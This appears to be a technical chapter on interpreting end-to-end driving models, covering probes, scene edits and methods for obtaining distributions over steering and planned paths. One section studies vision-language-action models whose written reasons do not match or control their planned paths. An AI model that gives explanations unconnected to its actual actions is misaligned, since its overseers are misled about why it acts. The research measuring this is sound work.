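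Even a probe with good controls shows only that a model encodes information, not that the model uses it. A probe could detect obstacles almost perfectly from Alpamayo-1.5's activations, but the model still drove into them. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see how its driving responds.

Jeon and colleagues did this with the probes they had already trained. A linear probe has a set of weights for each possible position of a nearby vehicle, and each set defines a direction in the space of activations. Adding that direction to the activations for one vehicle makes the probe more likely to predict that position. They could, for example, move a vehicle's predicted position into the car's own path without changing the scene. A second probe, on a later layer, decoded where the car planned to go.

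The decoded plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, in 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error in simulation, and in 40 of 64 for a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles. This suggests that the later layers use the predicted positions, at least some of the time. However, the outcome is a decoded plan rather than the steering itself, and a large artificial push can take the activations outside their normal range. Pushes of the same size in random directions would help show how much of the effect is specific to the vehicle's position.

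### Removing and inserting objects

Scene edits test more directly whether a driving model uses an object, by changing that object in the image. The engineer has to keep the car's speed, past motion and route the same.

Suppose a model assigns braking a probability of 0.70 when a pedestrian stands at a crossing. An engineer deletes the pedestrian, fills the gap with road and pavement, and the probability falls to 0.10. The obvious interpretation is that the pedestrian accounted for 0.60 of the original 0.70, and the crossing and everything else for the other 0.10.

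But the edit may have changed more than the pedestrian. The filled-in patch might be slightly blurred, or the pedestrian's shadow might remain on the road. The model was not trained on images like that, so its output for them is hard to predict, and these flaws could account for part of the fall in probability. The engineer can check by using the same tool to delete something irrelevant of similar size, such as a litter bin next to the pedestrian. If the probability then falls from 0.70 to 0.62, editing alone lowers it by about 0.08, which leaves roughly 0.52 of the original fall attributable to removing the pedestrian, assuming that the two effects add up. If it falls to 0.15 instead, the original experiment shows very little about how the model responds to pedestrians.

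Even a flawless edit can create a situation that is rare in training data. For example, if the human driver had already begun to brake, the recorded motion shows a car slowing down for an empty crossing.

An edit that has no effect is also easy to misread. The car in front may be braking for the same pedestrian, and its brake lights may be enough to keep the probability at 0.70 after the pedestrian is edited out. The model might still brake for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road. To find out, the engineer would have to remove the car in front from both versions of the image and compare them again.

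Better image-editing tools now leave less visible damage. *What Do They See?* (2026) builds Counter-nuScenes, a collection in which a generative model replaces each object in a scene, in turn, with realistic background. The paper argues that blacking out an object, as some earlier work did, introduces a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets.

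*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) compared three removal tools before choosing one. Five people rated the edited images for realism, complete removal and preservation of the surroundings. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it could also remove shadows and reflections. The researchers still inspected the final images by hand and discarded scenes in which, for instance, the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights remained. People may not notice every trace that affects a network, so the litter-bin control remains useful even with the best tool.

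Gagvani and colleagues tested their single-camera planner by editing scenes. Turning a green traffic light red changed the plan from driving on to a full stop, and adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Because the car's motion history and route stayed the same, only the image could have caused these differences.

Gagvani and colleagues then tested whether the internal features that responded to an edit also controlled braking. For red lights, stop signs and added pedestrians, they measured how much each feature changed with the edit and, separately, how much the planner braked when they amplified that feature. The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The edits show that the planner uses traffic lights,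 but this result explains little about how. The researchers caution that imperfect edits may have affected their results.

A policy can also use an object without using it sensibly. Jeon and colleagues randomly removed vehicles from simulated traffic, which should make driving easier. With no other vehicles left, their policies went off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. The policies depended on the other vehicles, perhaps because the training data contains few empty roads. They would have passed a test that only checked whether removing vehicles changed their behaviour.

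### Reasons that the model writes itself

A vision-language-action model may write "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing" before it produces a path. An assessor can read this as the reason for the manoeuvre only if the path depends on the text and the text changes when the scene does.

Early evaluations mostly graded only the text of an explanation. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) introduced DriveBench, which tests vision-language models on questions about driving scenes. One of its grading schemes awards 40 points out of 100 for the predicted action and the rest for justification, stated confidence, awareness of context and clarity. None of the points depend on whether the stated reason influenced the predicted action.

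DriveBench did expose a more basic problem by including damaged images and questions with no image. Models often gave plausible answers without proper visual evidence, according to a summary in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025). In one set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, about 78.6% of the correct answers were "going straight". A model could score well on that set without using the images by always giving that answer, like the always-straight steering rule.

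Asking better questions doesn't show that a model's answers are connected to its driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. It also measured how far each model's planned path was from the human driver's. The correlation between the share of correct answers and the path error was −0.1, which is close to zero. The model with the most accurate paths ranked seventh on the questions.

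With only 13 models, the correlation has a 95% interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.5, which leaves room for a substantial relationship in either direction. The correlation also compares models with one another, so it can't show whether any one model's path depends on its own text. Chembu and colleagues tested that on a single scene by replacing the written reasons with ones that called for different behaviour, and Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same.

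Manalu and colleagues ran a much larger test of this kind on four vision-language-action models. They edited the text each model had written, fed it back, and measured how far the path moved on average from the original. Because any rewording might shift the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For scale, they also measured the effect of blanking the cameras. The results below come from DriveLM scenes for AutoVLA and ORION, and from an NVIDIA dataset for the two Alpamayo models.

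| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text had more effect than rewriting it to call for a different manoeuvre. These models apparently depend more on the presence of text than on its meaning. For ORION, the rewritten decision moved the path no more than a paraphrase did.

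Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Removing the text hardly changed its path, but a false decision in the text moved the path by 0.64 metres on average and about two metres at the end. So the text can influence this model, even though the model seems to plan much the same path without it. This larger test suggests that the unchanged path in Chembu and colleagues' single scene was not typical.

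Manalu and colleagues describe the connection between text and action as weak, because even the 0.64 metres is only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison sets a high bar, since a car with no view of the road has lost far more than one given a misleading sentence. A difference of two metres at the end of a path can also put the car in another lane.

They also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, whose text often describes a small "nudge" within the lane. On a bend to the right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started. But the median endpoints of paths with "left" in the text and paths with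 "right" differed by only a centimetre, so the stated direction barely helped predict where the car would go.

AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, but rewriting the decision in that text barely changes the car's path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, offers an explanation. Some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend explicitly on the text. The two can then agree most of the time even if the text has little effect on the path. If AutoVLA's text reads "move left because of the stopped truck", an assessor has grounds to expect a move to the left, but not to believe that the truck caused it.

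*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor data of Alpamayo-R1 in eight ways on 1,996 clips. When the written explanation changed, the planned path moved by 21.82 metres on average, compared with 4.13 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation is therefore a useful sign that the path may have changed too, but this doesn't show that the explanation controls the path, because a severe disturbance can alter both separately.

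Tests that removed real objects gave more favorable results for the written explanations. In 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues deleted the object given as the reason for a model's driving decision, then had the model generate a new explanation and path. The new explanation never treated the deleted object as present, but the path didn't always match the explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation first gave a stopped truck as the reason to nudge right. After the truck was removed, the explanation gave another vehicle as the reason to nudge left, but the planned path stayed almost the same.

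### What a predictive distribution adds

The measured output limits what a scene edit can reveal. If an obstacle is in the middle of a wide road, half of all drivers might pass it on the left, at a steering angle of −6°, and half on the right, at 6°. As at the fork, a network trained on squared error would output the average, which here is 0°.

If the engineer deletes the obstacle, everybody drives straight on and the average is still 0°. The edit appears to have no effect, so the engineer might conclude that the network doesn't use the obstacle. If the model had an accurate predictive distribution, the engineer would clearly see it change from two peaks to one.

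The size of such a change can be measured by the total variation distance. For a set of possible actions with probabilities *p* before the edit and *q* after it, this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i| ,$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the pedestrian, with braking falling from 0.70 to 0.10 and not braking rising from 0.30 to 0.90, it is 0.60. For the obstacle in the road it is close to 1, although the average steering angle hasn't moved.

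The distribution also reveals effects too small to change the model's action. If deleting a parked van lowers the probability of braking from 0.70 to 0.55, a model that always takes the likelier action still brakes. The probabilities show that the van matters and that a slightly different scene might change the decision.

A predictive distribution can show which manoeuvres the model treats as possible and what probability it assigns to each, without any edit to the scene. The written explanations above each give a reason for one decision, and PilotNet's heatmap contains no information about alternatives.

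The distribution doesn't indicate its cause, so an assessor still needs a scene edit or a similar intervention to tell whether the pedestrian, the painted crossing or the car's own falling speed produced a braking probability of 0.70. It also can't reveal information that the model encodes but doesn't use, which a probe might find.

Many driving models, including PilotNet, don't output probabilities. Their designers would have to change the network, or run it differently, before anyone could look for a second peak.

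## Ways to obtain a distribution over actions

Engineers can get a distribution over actions by training a driving model to output probabilities, or by running it many times with something varied at random and looking at the spread of its outputs. These approaches often measure different kinds of uncertainty. Some popular versions can't produce two peaks at a fork in the road, no matter how well the network has recognised the fork.

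### Binned actions

PilotNet needs only a new last layer to produce a distribution. Engineers divide the range of steering angles into bins and give the network one output *z* per bin. A softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} .$$

The training loss for a frame is −log *p* of the bin that contains the driver's angle, which is called the cross-entropy. At the fork where half of the drivers go straight and half take the exit, the average loss is

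$$-\tfrac12\log p_{\text{straight}}-\tfrac12\log p_{\text{exit}} ,$$

and it is smallest when both probabilities are one half. If 80% of drivers go straight, it is smallest at 0.8 and 0.2. Training keeps the bins in between close to zero, because any probability there would leave less for the angles that people drove.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets*, trained networks of this kind on 21,808 dashcam videos. One version chose between going straight, stopping, turning left and turning right. When the car was some distance behind a stopped car, this version gave going and stopping roughly equal probabilities, then favored stopping as the gap closed. Another version used 180 bins to predict how quickly the car would turn over the next third of a second. As the car began a left turn at an intersection, this version gave most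 of the probability to turning left, a little to going straight, and almost none to the directions in between, which led into a wall. These examples show that a softmax can produce two sensible peaks, but they are only a few illustrative frames and don't establish how often it does.

Xu and colleagues got their worst results from bins of equal width and their best from bins that each contained the same share of the recorded driving. The latter are narrow near straight ahead, where most of the data is, and wide for sharp turns. An assessor who looks for peaks must therefore divide each probability by the width of its bin. For example, a probability of 0.04 in a bin 4° wide is a density of 0.01 per degree, while 0.02 in a bin 0.1° wide is 0.2 per degree. A bar chart of the undivided probabilities would make the first bin look more important.

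Cross-entropy also treats neighbouring bins as unrelated, so it penalizes a prediction one bin off as much as one many bins off. To reduce this effect, Xu and colleagues spread each training label slightly over the bins next to it.

A softmax needs one pass through the network and captures aleatoric uncertainty. It captures epistemic uncertainty poorly, because a network can assign a high probability to one bin for an image unlike anything in its training data. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on highways that is then given a picture of a dirt track.

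### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network (MDN) avoids bins by building a smooth curve out of several Gaussians. For an image *x*, it outputs a weight *w*, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of *K* components, and the predictive density of the steering angle *y* is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_k(x)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu_k(x))^2}{2\sigma_k^2(x)}\right).$$

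The weights usually come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded angles,

$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

which is small when the density is high at the angles that drivers chose.

Suppose angles at the fork vary by about half a degree within each branch. An MDN can put one component at 0° and another at 10°, each with weight ½ and a standard deviation of 0.5°. The density is about 0.4 per degree at 0° and 10°, and practically zero at 5°. The average loss is 1.42 per frame, compared with 3.03 for the best single Gaussian, so training strongly favours the two-peaked distribution.

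A mixture can have fewer peaks than components. Two equally weighted Gaussians of the same width form separate peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, components at 0° and 3° with standard deviations of 2° merge into one peak, so an assessor should count peaks in the density itself. Engineers also have to choose *K* in advance. They usually set a minimum for σ, because otherwise a component can shrink onto a single training example and raise the likelihood without limit.

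An MDN needs one forward pass and, like a softmax, captures aleatoric uncertainty. Hoffmann and Klein describe MDNs as easy to train and only slightly different from an ordinary network, but note that their densities are often poorly calibrated.

### MC dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. In MC dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network *T* times and use the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. This requires no new architecture if the network already uses dropout.

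Michelmore and colleagues did this with a PilotNet trained on squared error, using *T* = 128. Writing ŷₜ for the angle from pass *t*, they estimated the mean and variance as

$$\bar y=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(y)\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\bar y^{\,2}.$$

The constant 1/τ represents noise in the data and is the same for every image. With the paper's τ of 0.00328, it is about 305. If the angles are in degrees, that is a standard deviation of more than 17°, in a simulator whose steering only ranges from −25° to 25°. The absolute variance is therefore not very meaningful, but differences in variance between images could still be.

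With MC dropout, only the spread of the 128 angles changes from image to image, and this spread is easy to misread. At the fork, a network trained on squared error outputs the average, about 5°, and switching off some of its units might give 4.9°, 5.1° and 5.0°. The passes agree, so the distribution has one narrow peak at 5°, even though the network may have recognised the fork.

When a network is trained with squared error, each MC dropout pass estimates the average action, and the spread across passes measures how much those estimates disagree. This disagreement can be a useful sign of epistemic uncertainty, but a single peak is not evidence that the model has missed an alternative. Passes may also split into two clusters in an unfamiliar scene, but this would not show that drivers have two options there. The disagreement also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses.

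The problem comes from the squared error, so MC dropout works better on a network that already outputs probabilities. Michelmore and colleagues built a second PilotNet with 200 bins of 0.25° and a softmax. Each pass now gives a whole distribution. Averaging the probability of each bin *c* over the passes gives *p̄*, whose spread they measured with the predictive entropy

$$H=-\sum_c \bar p_c\log\bar p_c .$$

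They also computed the mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes from *H*:

$$I=H+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_c p_{c,t}\log p_{c,t} .$$

Two networks can both average 50% straight and 50% exit across their passes, so that *H* is log 2, or 0.69, for each. In the first network, every pass gives 50/50, so the passes agree and the mutual information is 0. In the second, half of the passes give 100% straight and the other half give 100% exit, so each pass has zero entropy and the mutual information is 0.69. Mutual information can therefore distinguish a split learned from many drives from one that reflects ignorance, provided that the passes disagree when data is scarce.

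Michelmore and colleagues' variation ratio, the share of passes whose most likely bin differs from the most common choice, is less helpful here. When every pass is split about 50/50 between two bins, tiny changes decide which bin is most likely, so the ratio can be close to one half for both networks.

This takes 128 passes per image. On a desktop PC, Michelmore and colleagues ran it fast enough to keep up with a simulator that sent 6 frames per second, while the simulated car drove at about 15 mph. At that frame rate, a car travelling at 108 km/h would move five metres between frames. Michelmore and colleagues also tested whether these measures rise before a crash, which is a separate use from finding which manoeuvres a model treats as possible.

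### Deep ensembles

In a deep ensemble, engineers train *M* copies of a network from different random starting weights and average their predictive distributions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x) .$$

If copy *m* outputs a Gaussian with mean μₘ and variance σₘ², the variance of the average splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2}_{\text{average spread}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m\mu_m^2-\bar\mu^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

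The average spread roughly corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement to epistemic uncertainty. At a familiar fork in the road, five copies might all output a mean of 5° and a standard deviation of 5°. The total variance is then 25, and none of it comes from disagreement. In an unfamiliar scene, they might output means of −8°, −3°, 0°, 4° and 12°, each with a standard deviation of 1°. The total variance is then 46.6, of which 45.6 comes from disagreement.

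The five Gaussians at the fork still add up to a single peak at 5°, so an ensemble of squared-error networks has the same weakness as MC dropout. An ensemble of softmax networks or MDNs can show both branches. All copies learn from the same recordings, so if no recorded driver took the exit, every copy may confidently output "straight".

Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Hoffmann and Klein point out that a car's computer can't always evaluate enough networks in parallel. They raise a similar objection to Bayesian neural networks, which learn a distribution for every weight and so need at least twice as many parameters.

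### Scored sets of trajectories

Bins become impractical when the model plans a path. A path of six points has twelve coordinates, and cutting each coordinate into only ten bins would give a trillion combinations. The planner in *VADv2* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead assigns a probability to each path on a fixed list, which the paper calls a planning vocabulary.

The version that Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published uses 4,096 paths, each covering three seconds. The procedure is:

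1. Start the list with a random path from the recorded driving.
2. Add the recorded path whose endpoint is farthest from the endpoints of those already on the list, and repeat until the list is full.
3. For each training frame, label the listed path closest to the driver's actual path as 1 and all the others as 0.
4. Train the network with cross-entropy to predict these labels from the scene.

Choosing paths by distance ensures that the list includes unusual manoeuvres. The list also fits the data quite closely, since recorded paths in NAVSIM are on average 0.102 m from the nearest listed path.

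Jiang and colleagues tested whether a distribution helps by replacing VADv2's scoring with a network that outputs one path. On recorded drives in the CARLA simulator, the two versions were almost equally accurate, with errors after three seconds of 0.225 m for the scored list and 0.223 m for the single path. When they drove, the scored list achieved a driving score of 85.1 and the single path 74.6. These results are consistent with averaging between manoeuvres doing little harm in an open-loop test but more harm on the road. Some of the difference may instead come from VADv2's "conflict loss", which lowers the probability of paths that hit another road user or leave the road. The single-path version presumably couldn't use this loss in the same form.

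The conflict loss also lowers the probabilities of paths that would have led to a collision, so the probabilities don't only reflect how often drivers chose each path. The published formula applies a sigmoid to each path's score separately, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The 4,096 values therefore don't have to add up to 1, and an assessor would have to rescale them before treating them as a distribution.

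A long list also contains many versions of the same manoeuvre. Suppose 200 paths go straight on at slightly different speeds, each with a probability of 0.2%, while a single left turn has 5%. The left turn is the most likely path, but going straight has a total probability of 40%. Jiang and colleagues' planner follows the most likely path, so it would turn left here. An assessor should add up the probabilities within each manoeuvre before comparing them. Their finding that VADv2's five best paths all score between 87.5 and 89.3 on NAVSIM doesn't show that the planner offers different manoeuvres, because the five could be near-copies.

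VADv2 runs almost as fast as the older VAD planner, which outputs its path directly. On the same graphics card, VADv2 took 125 milliseconds per frame and VAD took 118.

Later planners use lists of different sizes, and some adjust the listed paths to fit the scene. *Radar2Plan* (2026) compares several designs for radar data, including a VADv2-style planner with only 64 paths and another that generates three candidate paths and scores each one. A fixed list may not include the best path for a scene. *DiffVLA* (2025) addresses this by adding random noise to listed paths, refining 32 of them to fit the scene, and scoring each one.

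### Diffusion planners

That refinement is a form of diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In training, engineers take a recorded path τ⁰ and mix it with random noise ε:

$$\tau^k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,\tau^0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon .$$

The value of ᾱₖ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *k* increases, so noise gradually replaces the path. The network receives the noisy path, the scene and the step *k*, and learns to output the original path. To plan, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each step. Different starting noise can lead to different paths, so many runs give a sample from the predictive distribution.

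The training loss is usually a squared error, so the network still predicts an average, but the average is taken over the recorded paths that could have produced its noisy input. When the input is pure noise, that average is about 5° at the fork. Once the partly cleaned path leans towards the exit, most of the recorded paths that could have produced it took the exit, so the average moves towards 10°.

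This takes several steps to work well. If an idealised planner that had learned the fork perfectly used two steps, and started the second from an equal mix of path and noise, about 42% of its samples would land between 2.5° and 7.5°, where nobody drove. More steps would move these samples towards the branches.

The number of samples also matters, because a small set can miss rare manoeuvres. If a manoeuvre has a true probability of 2%, 20 samples miss it about 67% of the time, while 128 samples miss it only 7.5% of the time.

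Many diffusion planners aren't end-to-end driving models. According to *MOJITO* (2026), most of them still need a scene description made of lanes and objects and can't work from raw sensor data.

### EnDfuser and its safety rule

*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) introduces EnDfuser, which works from sensor data. It joins a new diffusion planner to the perception part of TransFuser++, an existing model that combines a camera image with laser measurements.

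EnDfuser runs its perception part once per frame. Its planner combines the output with the car's speed and the next target point on the route, then turns 128 sets of random noise into 128 candidate paths in parallel, using only two denoising steps. Each path has eight points, 250 milliseconds apart, and covers two seconds. EnDfuser follows one candidate chosen at random.

On a powerful graphics card, EnDfuser processed about 29 frames per second when drawing 128 candidates and 30 when drawing one. Increasing the number of steps to 16 slowed it more, to 15 frames per second. TransFuser++ itself ran at 33.

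Wintel and colleagues measure uncertainty by computing a target speed for each of the 128 candidates from the distance between two of its points, then taking the variance of those speeds. Their safety rule sets the target speed to zero if the variance exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 0.4, a standard deviation of about 0.63 m/s. They tested the rule on two closed-loop benchmarks in CARLA. LAV uses towns that were not in the training data, and Longest6 uses the training towns with denser traffic.

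| Model | LAV driving score | Longest6 driving score |
|---|---|---|
| EnDfuser without the rule | 76.4 | 62.6 |
| EnDfuser with the rule | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| TransFuser++ | 70 | 69 |

Wintel and colleagues report the LAV result as a gain of 1.7%, but it is a gain of 1.7 points, or 2.2% of the original score. The gain may be noise. The scores are averages over 27 evaluations, with standard deviations of 5 and 4, so the gain is about 1.4 standard errors if all 27 are treated as independent. The evaluations used only three trained models, which weakens the evidence further. Using four denoising steps instead of two, without any safety rule, also gave a score of 78.1.

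On Longest6, the rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score fell because the car ran out of time more often. A car that brakes more also drives more slowly, which could prevent collisions by itself. Wintel and colleagues checked this on LAV by simply lowering EnDfuser's speed. Lowering it by 1 km/h improved the score about as much as the rule did, but with more timeouts. So the rule probably brakes at somewhat better moments than chance.

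Inspecting individual scenes is more informative about what the planner responds to. The variance was higher near intersections and bends than on straight roads. Of the 100 frames with the highest variance in one Longest6 evaluation, 83 involved interactions with other road users and 17 had no visible cause. This suggests that EnDfuser takes other vehicles into account when it plans its speed. However, many ordinary frames in dense traffic would also involve interactions, so a count for those frames is needed for comparison. In another scene, EnDfuser changed lanes during a right turn and hit the car beside it without any rise in variance.

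The paper also states that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of roughly 700,000 frames. That would be fewer than seven frames, which is hard to reconcile with braking often enough to cause extra timeouts. Perhaps the intended figure was the fraction 0.001, and the percent sign is a mistake.

Variance also discards much of the information in the 128 candidates. It is about 0.42 both when half of the candidates plan to drive at 4 m/s and half at 5.3 m/s, and when they are spread evenly between 3.5 and 5.75 m/s. Wintel and colleagues sometimes saw separate peaks in the speeds and suggest using entropy or the number of peaks instead. They also acknowledge that variance can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Although they call their method "ensemble diffusion", all the candidates come from one network with one set of weights, so it can't measure disagreement between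 networks as a deep ensemble does.

EnDfuser's training data may also limit how many options it can learn. The driving in that data was done by a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal data. Because EnDfuser receives the route, much of the remaining uncertainty probably concerns information available to the program but not to EnDfuser.

### Samples that collapse onto one trajectory

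Other developers report that diffusion planners often generate the same path whatever noise they start from. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DiffusionDriveV2* with 20 candidate paths per scene on NAVSIM. Their diversity score is the average distance between pairs of candidates, as a percentage of how far the candidates travel. They also scored the driving quality of the best candidate, the best five and the best ten.

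| Planner | Diversity | Best candidate | Best five | Best ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 |

A diversity of 0.1 means that candidates 20 metres ahead of the car are about two centimetres apart. Generating 20 paths with such a planner is pointless, and its single peak at a fork would be very little evidence of whether it had recognised the other road.

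DiffusionDrive prevents the collapse by starting from noisy versions of typical paths, called anchors, instead of pure noise. Zou and colleagues write its distribution for a scene *z* as

$$p(\tau\mid z)=\sum_k s(a_k\mid z)\,\mathcal N\!\left(\tau;\,a_k+\mu_k(z),\,\Sigma_k(z)\right),$$

where *s* is the probability of anchor *aₖ*, and μₖ and Σₖ describe how paths from that anchor shift and vary in this scene. This is the mixture density again, with whole paths in place of steering angles and components that start from fixed positions.

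A planner that starts from a left-turn anchor and a straight-on anchor will produce a spread of paths on almost any road, even one without a left turn. In training, DiffusionDrive corrects only the path from the anchor closest to what the driver did. For the other anchors, the model learns only to give the path a low score, not to make it safe, and some of these paths lead to collisions. Varied candidates are therefore not evidence that the model rates them all as valid. An assessor also needs the scores *s*, and should check that they change between a fork and a straight road.

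DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning, which rewards good candidates and penalises collisions. It mostly compares candidates from the same anchor, because comparing turning directly with going straight would favour the more common manoeuvre and cause mode collapse again. The rewards improve the candidates but also move the distribution away from what drivers do.

*DIVER* (2025) attributes the collapse to imitation learning, because each recorded scene contains only one driver's path. It finds the same clustering in planners that score several candidates, including VADv2. This can't be the whole explanation, because a softmax network also receives one answer per frame and can still learn the 50/50 split at the fork from many drivers' choices. The collapse may also occur because a large planner rarely sees two scenes that look the same to it, and because the route and the car's current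 motion often settle the manoeuvre. In that case, part of the collapse would be correct, but this would hardly justify a collapse to within two centimetres.

Developers disagree about the remedy. *Map-World* (2025) argues that anchors and separate selection modules make the variety of a planner's outputs depend on choices its designers made in advance. *TransDiffuser* (2025) uses no anchors and instead changes how the network combines sensor inputs so that its internal features overlap less.

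### Choosing a method

For a model that outputs a steering angle, softmax bins or a mixture density network (MDN) are the obvious choice for finding out which manoeuvres the model treats as possible. Either can represent both branches of a fork in the road in one forward pass. Adding MC dropout or a small ensemble also gives some indication of epistemic uncertainty, but requires more computation. Hoffmann and Klein's IC-NLM is another option that yields a full steering-angle density in one pass.

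If an assessor has only a trained squared-error network, MC dropout may be the only method that requires no retraining. The assessor can use it to look for unfamiliar scenes, but shouldn't rely on the number of peaks in the distribution it produces.

For a model that plans a path, a scored list of candidate paths is easier to interpret than diffusion samples because its probabilities are explicit. With a diffusion planner, the assessor should first test whether the samples vary at all in scenes where drivers are known to have made different choices.

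| Method | Main uncertainty captured | Can show both branches of a fork | Cost while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax bins | Aleatoric | Yes | One pass |
| Mixture density network | Aleatoric | Yes, with at least two components | One pass |
| MC dropout on a squared-error network | Epistemic, roughly | No, it averages the branches | Many passes, such as 128 |
| MC dropout on a softmax network | Both, roughly | Yes | Many passes, such as 128 |
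| Ensemble of squared-error networks | Epistemic, roughly | No, it averages the branches | One pass per network |
| Ensemble of softmax networks or MDNs | Both, roughly | Yes | One pass per network |
| Scored set of trajectories | Aleatoric, altered by any collision penalty | Yes, if the list contains both | One pass that scores every path |
| Diffusion planner | Mostly aleatoric | Yes, unless the samples collapse | Two or more denoising steps, with samples in parallel |

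## A copula model for steering-angle densities

The implicit copula neural linear model (IC-NLM) builds its steering-angle density from the overall distribution of angles in the training data, which it shifts and narrows according to the image. Klein, Nott and Smith (2019) developed the method in *Marginally-calibrated deep distributional regression*, mainly to estimate the parameters of complex models, such as one for vole numbers in northern Europe. Hoffmann and Klein gave it its current name, applied it to PilotNet and found a faster way to fit it.

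The procedure is:

1. Estimate the overall distribution *F_Y* of the recorded steering angles, where *F_Y*(*y*) is the share of angles below *y*.
2. Turn each angle into a score, *z* = Φ⁻¹(*F_Y*(*y*)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
3. Train PilotNet to predict *z* from the image.
4. Keep the ten numbers ψ(*x*) that the trained network computes for an image *x* just before its output.
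5. Fit a Bayesian linear model that predicts *z* from these ten numbers.
6. For a new image, compute a density for *z* and convert it back into a density over angles.

### Steering angles as scores

Hoffmann and Klein estimate the overall distribution by placing a narrow Gaussian on every recorded angle and averaging the Gaussians. They limit the angles to between −50° and 50°, because larger ones come from manoeuvres such as U-turns and parking. Most angles on the highway are within 15° of straight ahead.

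An angle at the median of the overall distribution has a score of 0, one at the 90th percentile has 1.28, and one at the 10th percentile has −1.28. Across the whole training set, the scores follow a standard Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the angles.

This conversion spreads out the small angles. On the validation frames, about 33% of angles are within 0.5° of straight ahead, 65% within 2° and 93% within 5°. If left and right turns were equally common, an angle of 0.5° would have a score of 0.43, 2° a score of 0.94 and 5° a score of 1.83. Half a degree of steering therefore changes the score by 0.43 near straight ahead, but by only about 0.15 between 2° and 5°. PilotNet now minimises the squared error of the score, so a half-degree error near straight ahead adds about eight times as much to the loss as one between 2° and 5°.

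That may explain why the IC-NLM is more accurate at fine tolerances than a PilotNet trained on the angles themselves. With the better of its two priors, the IC-NLM is within 1° of the driver on 58.2% of frames, compared with 52.9% for PilotNet. At a tolerance of 5°, the two are practically equal in accuracy. However, the IC-NLM also has a different last layer. Training PilotNet on the scores without that layer would show how much of the improvement comes from the conversion.

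### Ten features and a linear model

Once PilotNet is trained, its weights stay fixed. The linear model combines its ten features with ten new weights β and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\tilde z=\psi(x)^\top\beta+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,1).$$

The model is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a prior distribution for the weights and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. Suppose the prior has mean zero and covariance *P*⁻¹. Before the update, the variance of z̃ is 1 + ψᵀ*P*⁻¹ψ, which differs from image to image. The method removes this difference by multiplying z̃ by

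$$s(x)=\bigl(1+\psi(x)^\top P^{-1}\psi(x)\bigr)^{-1/2},$$

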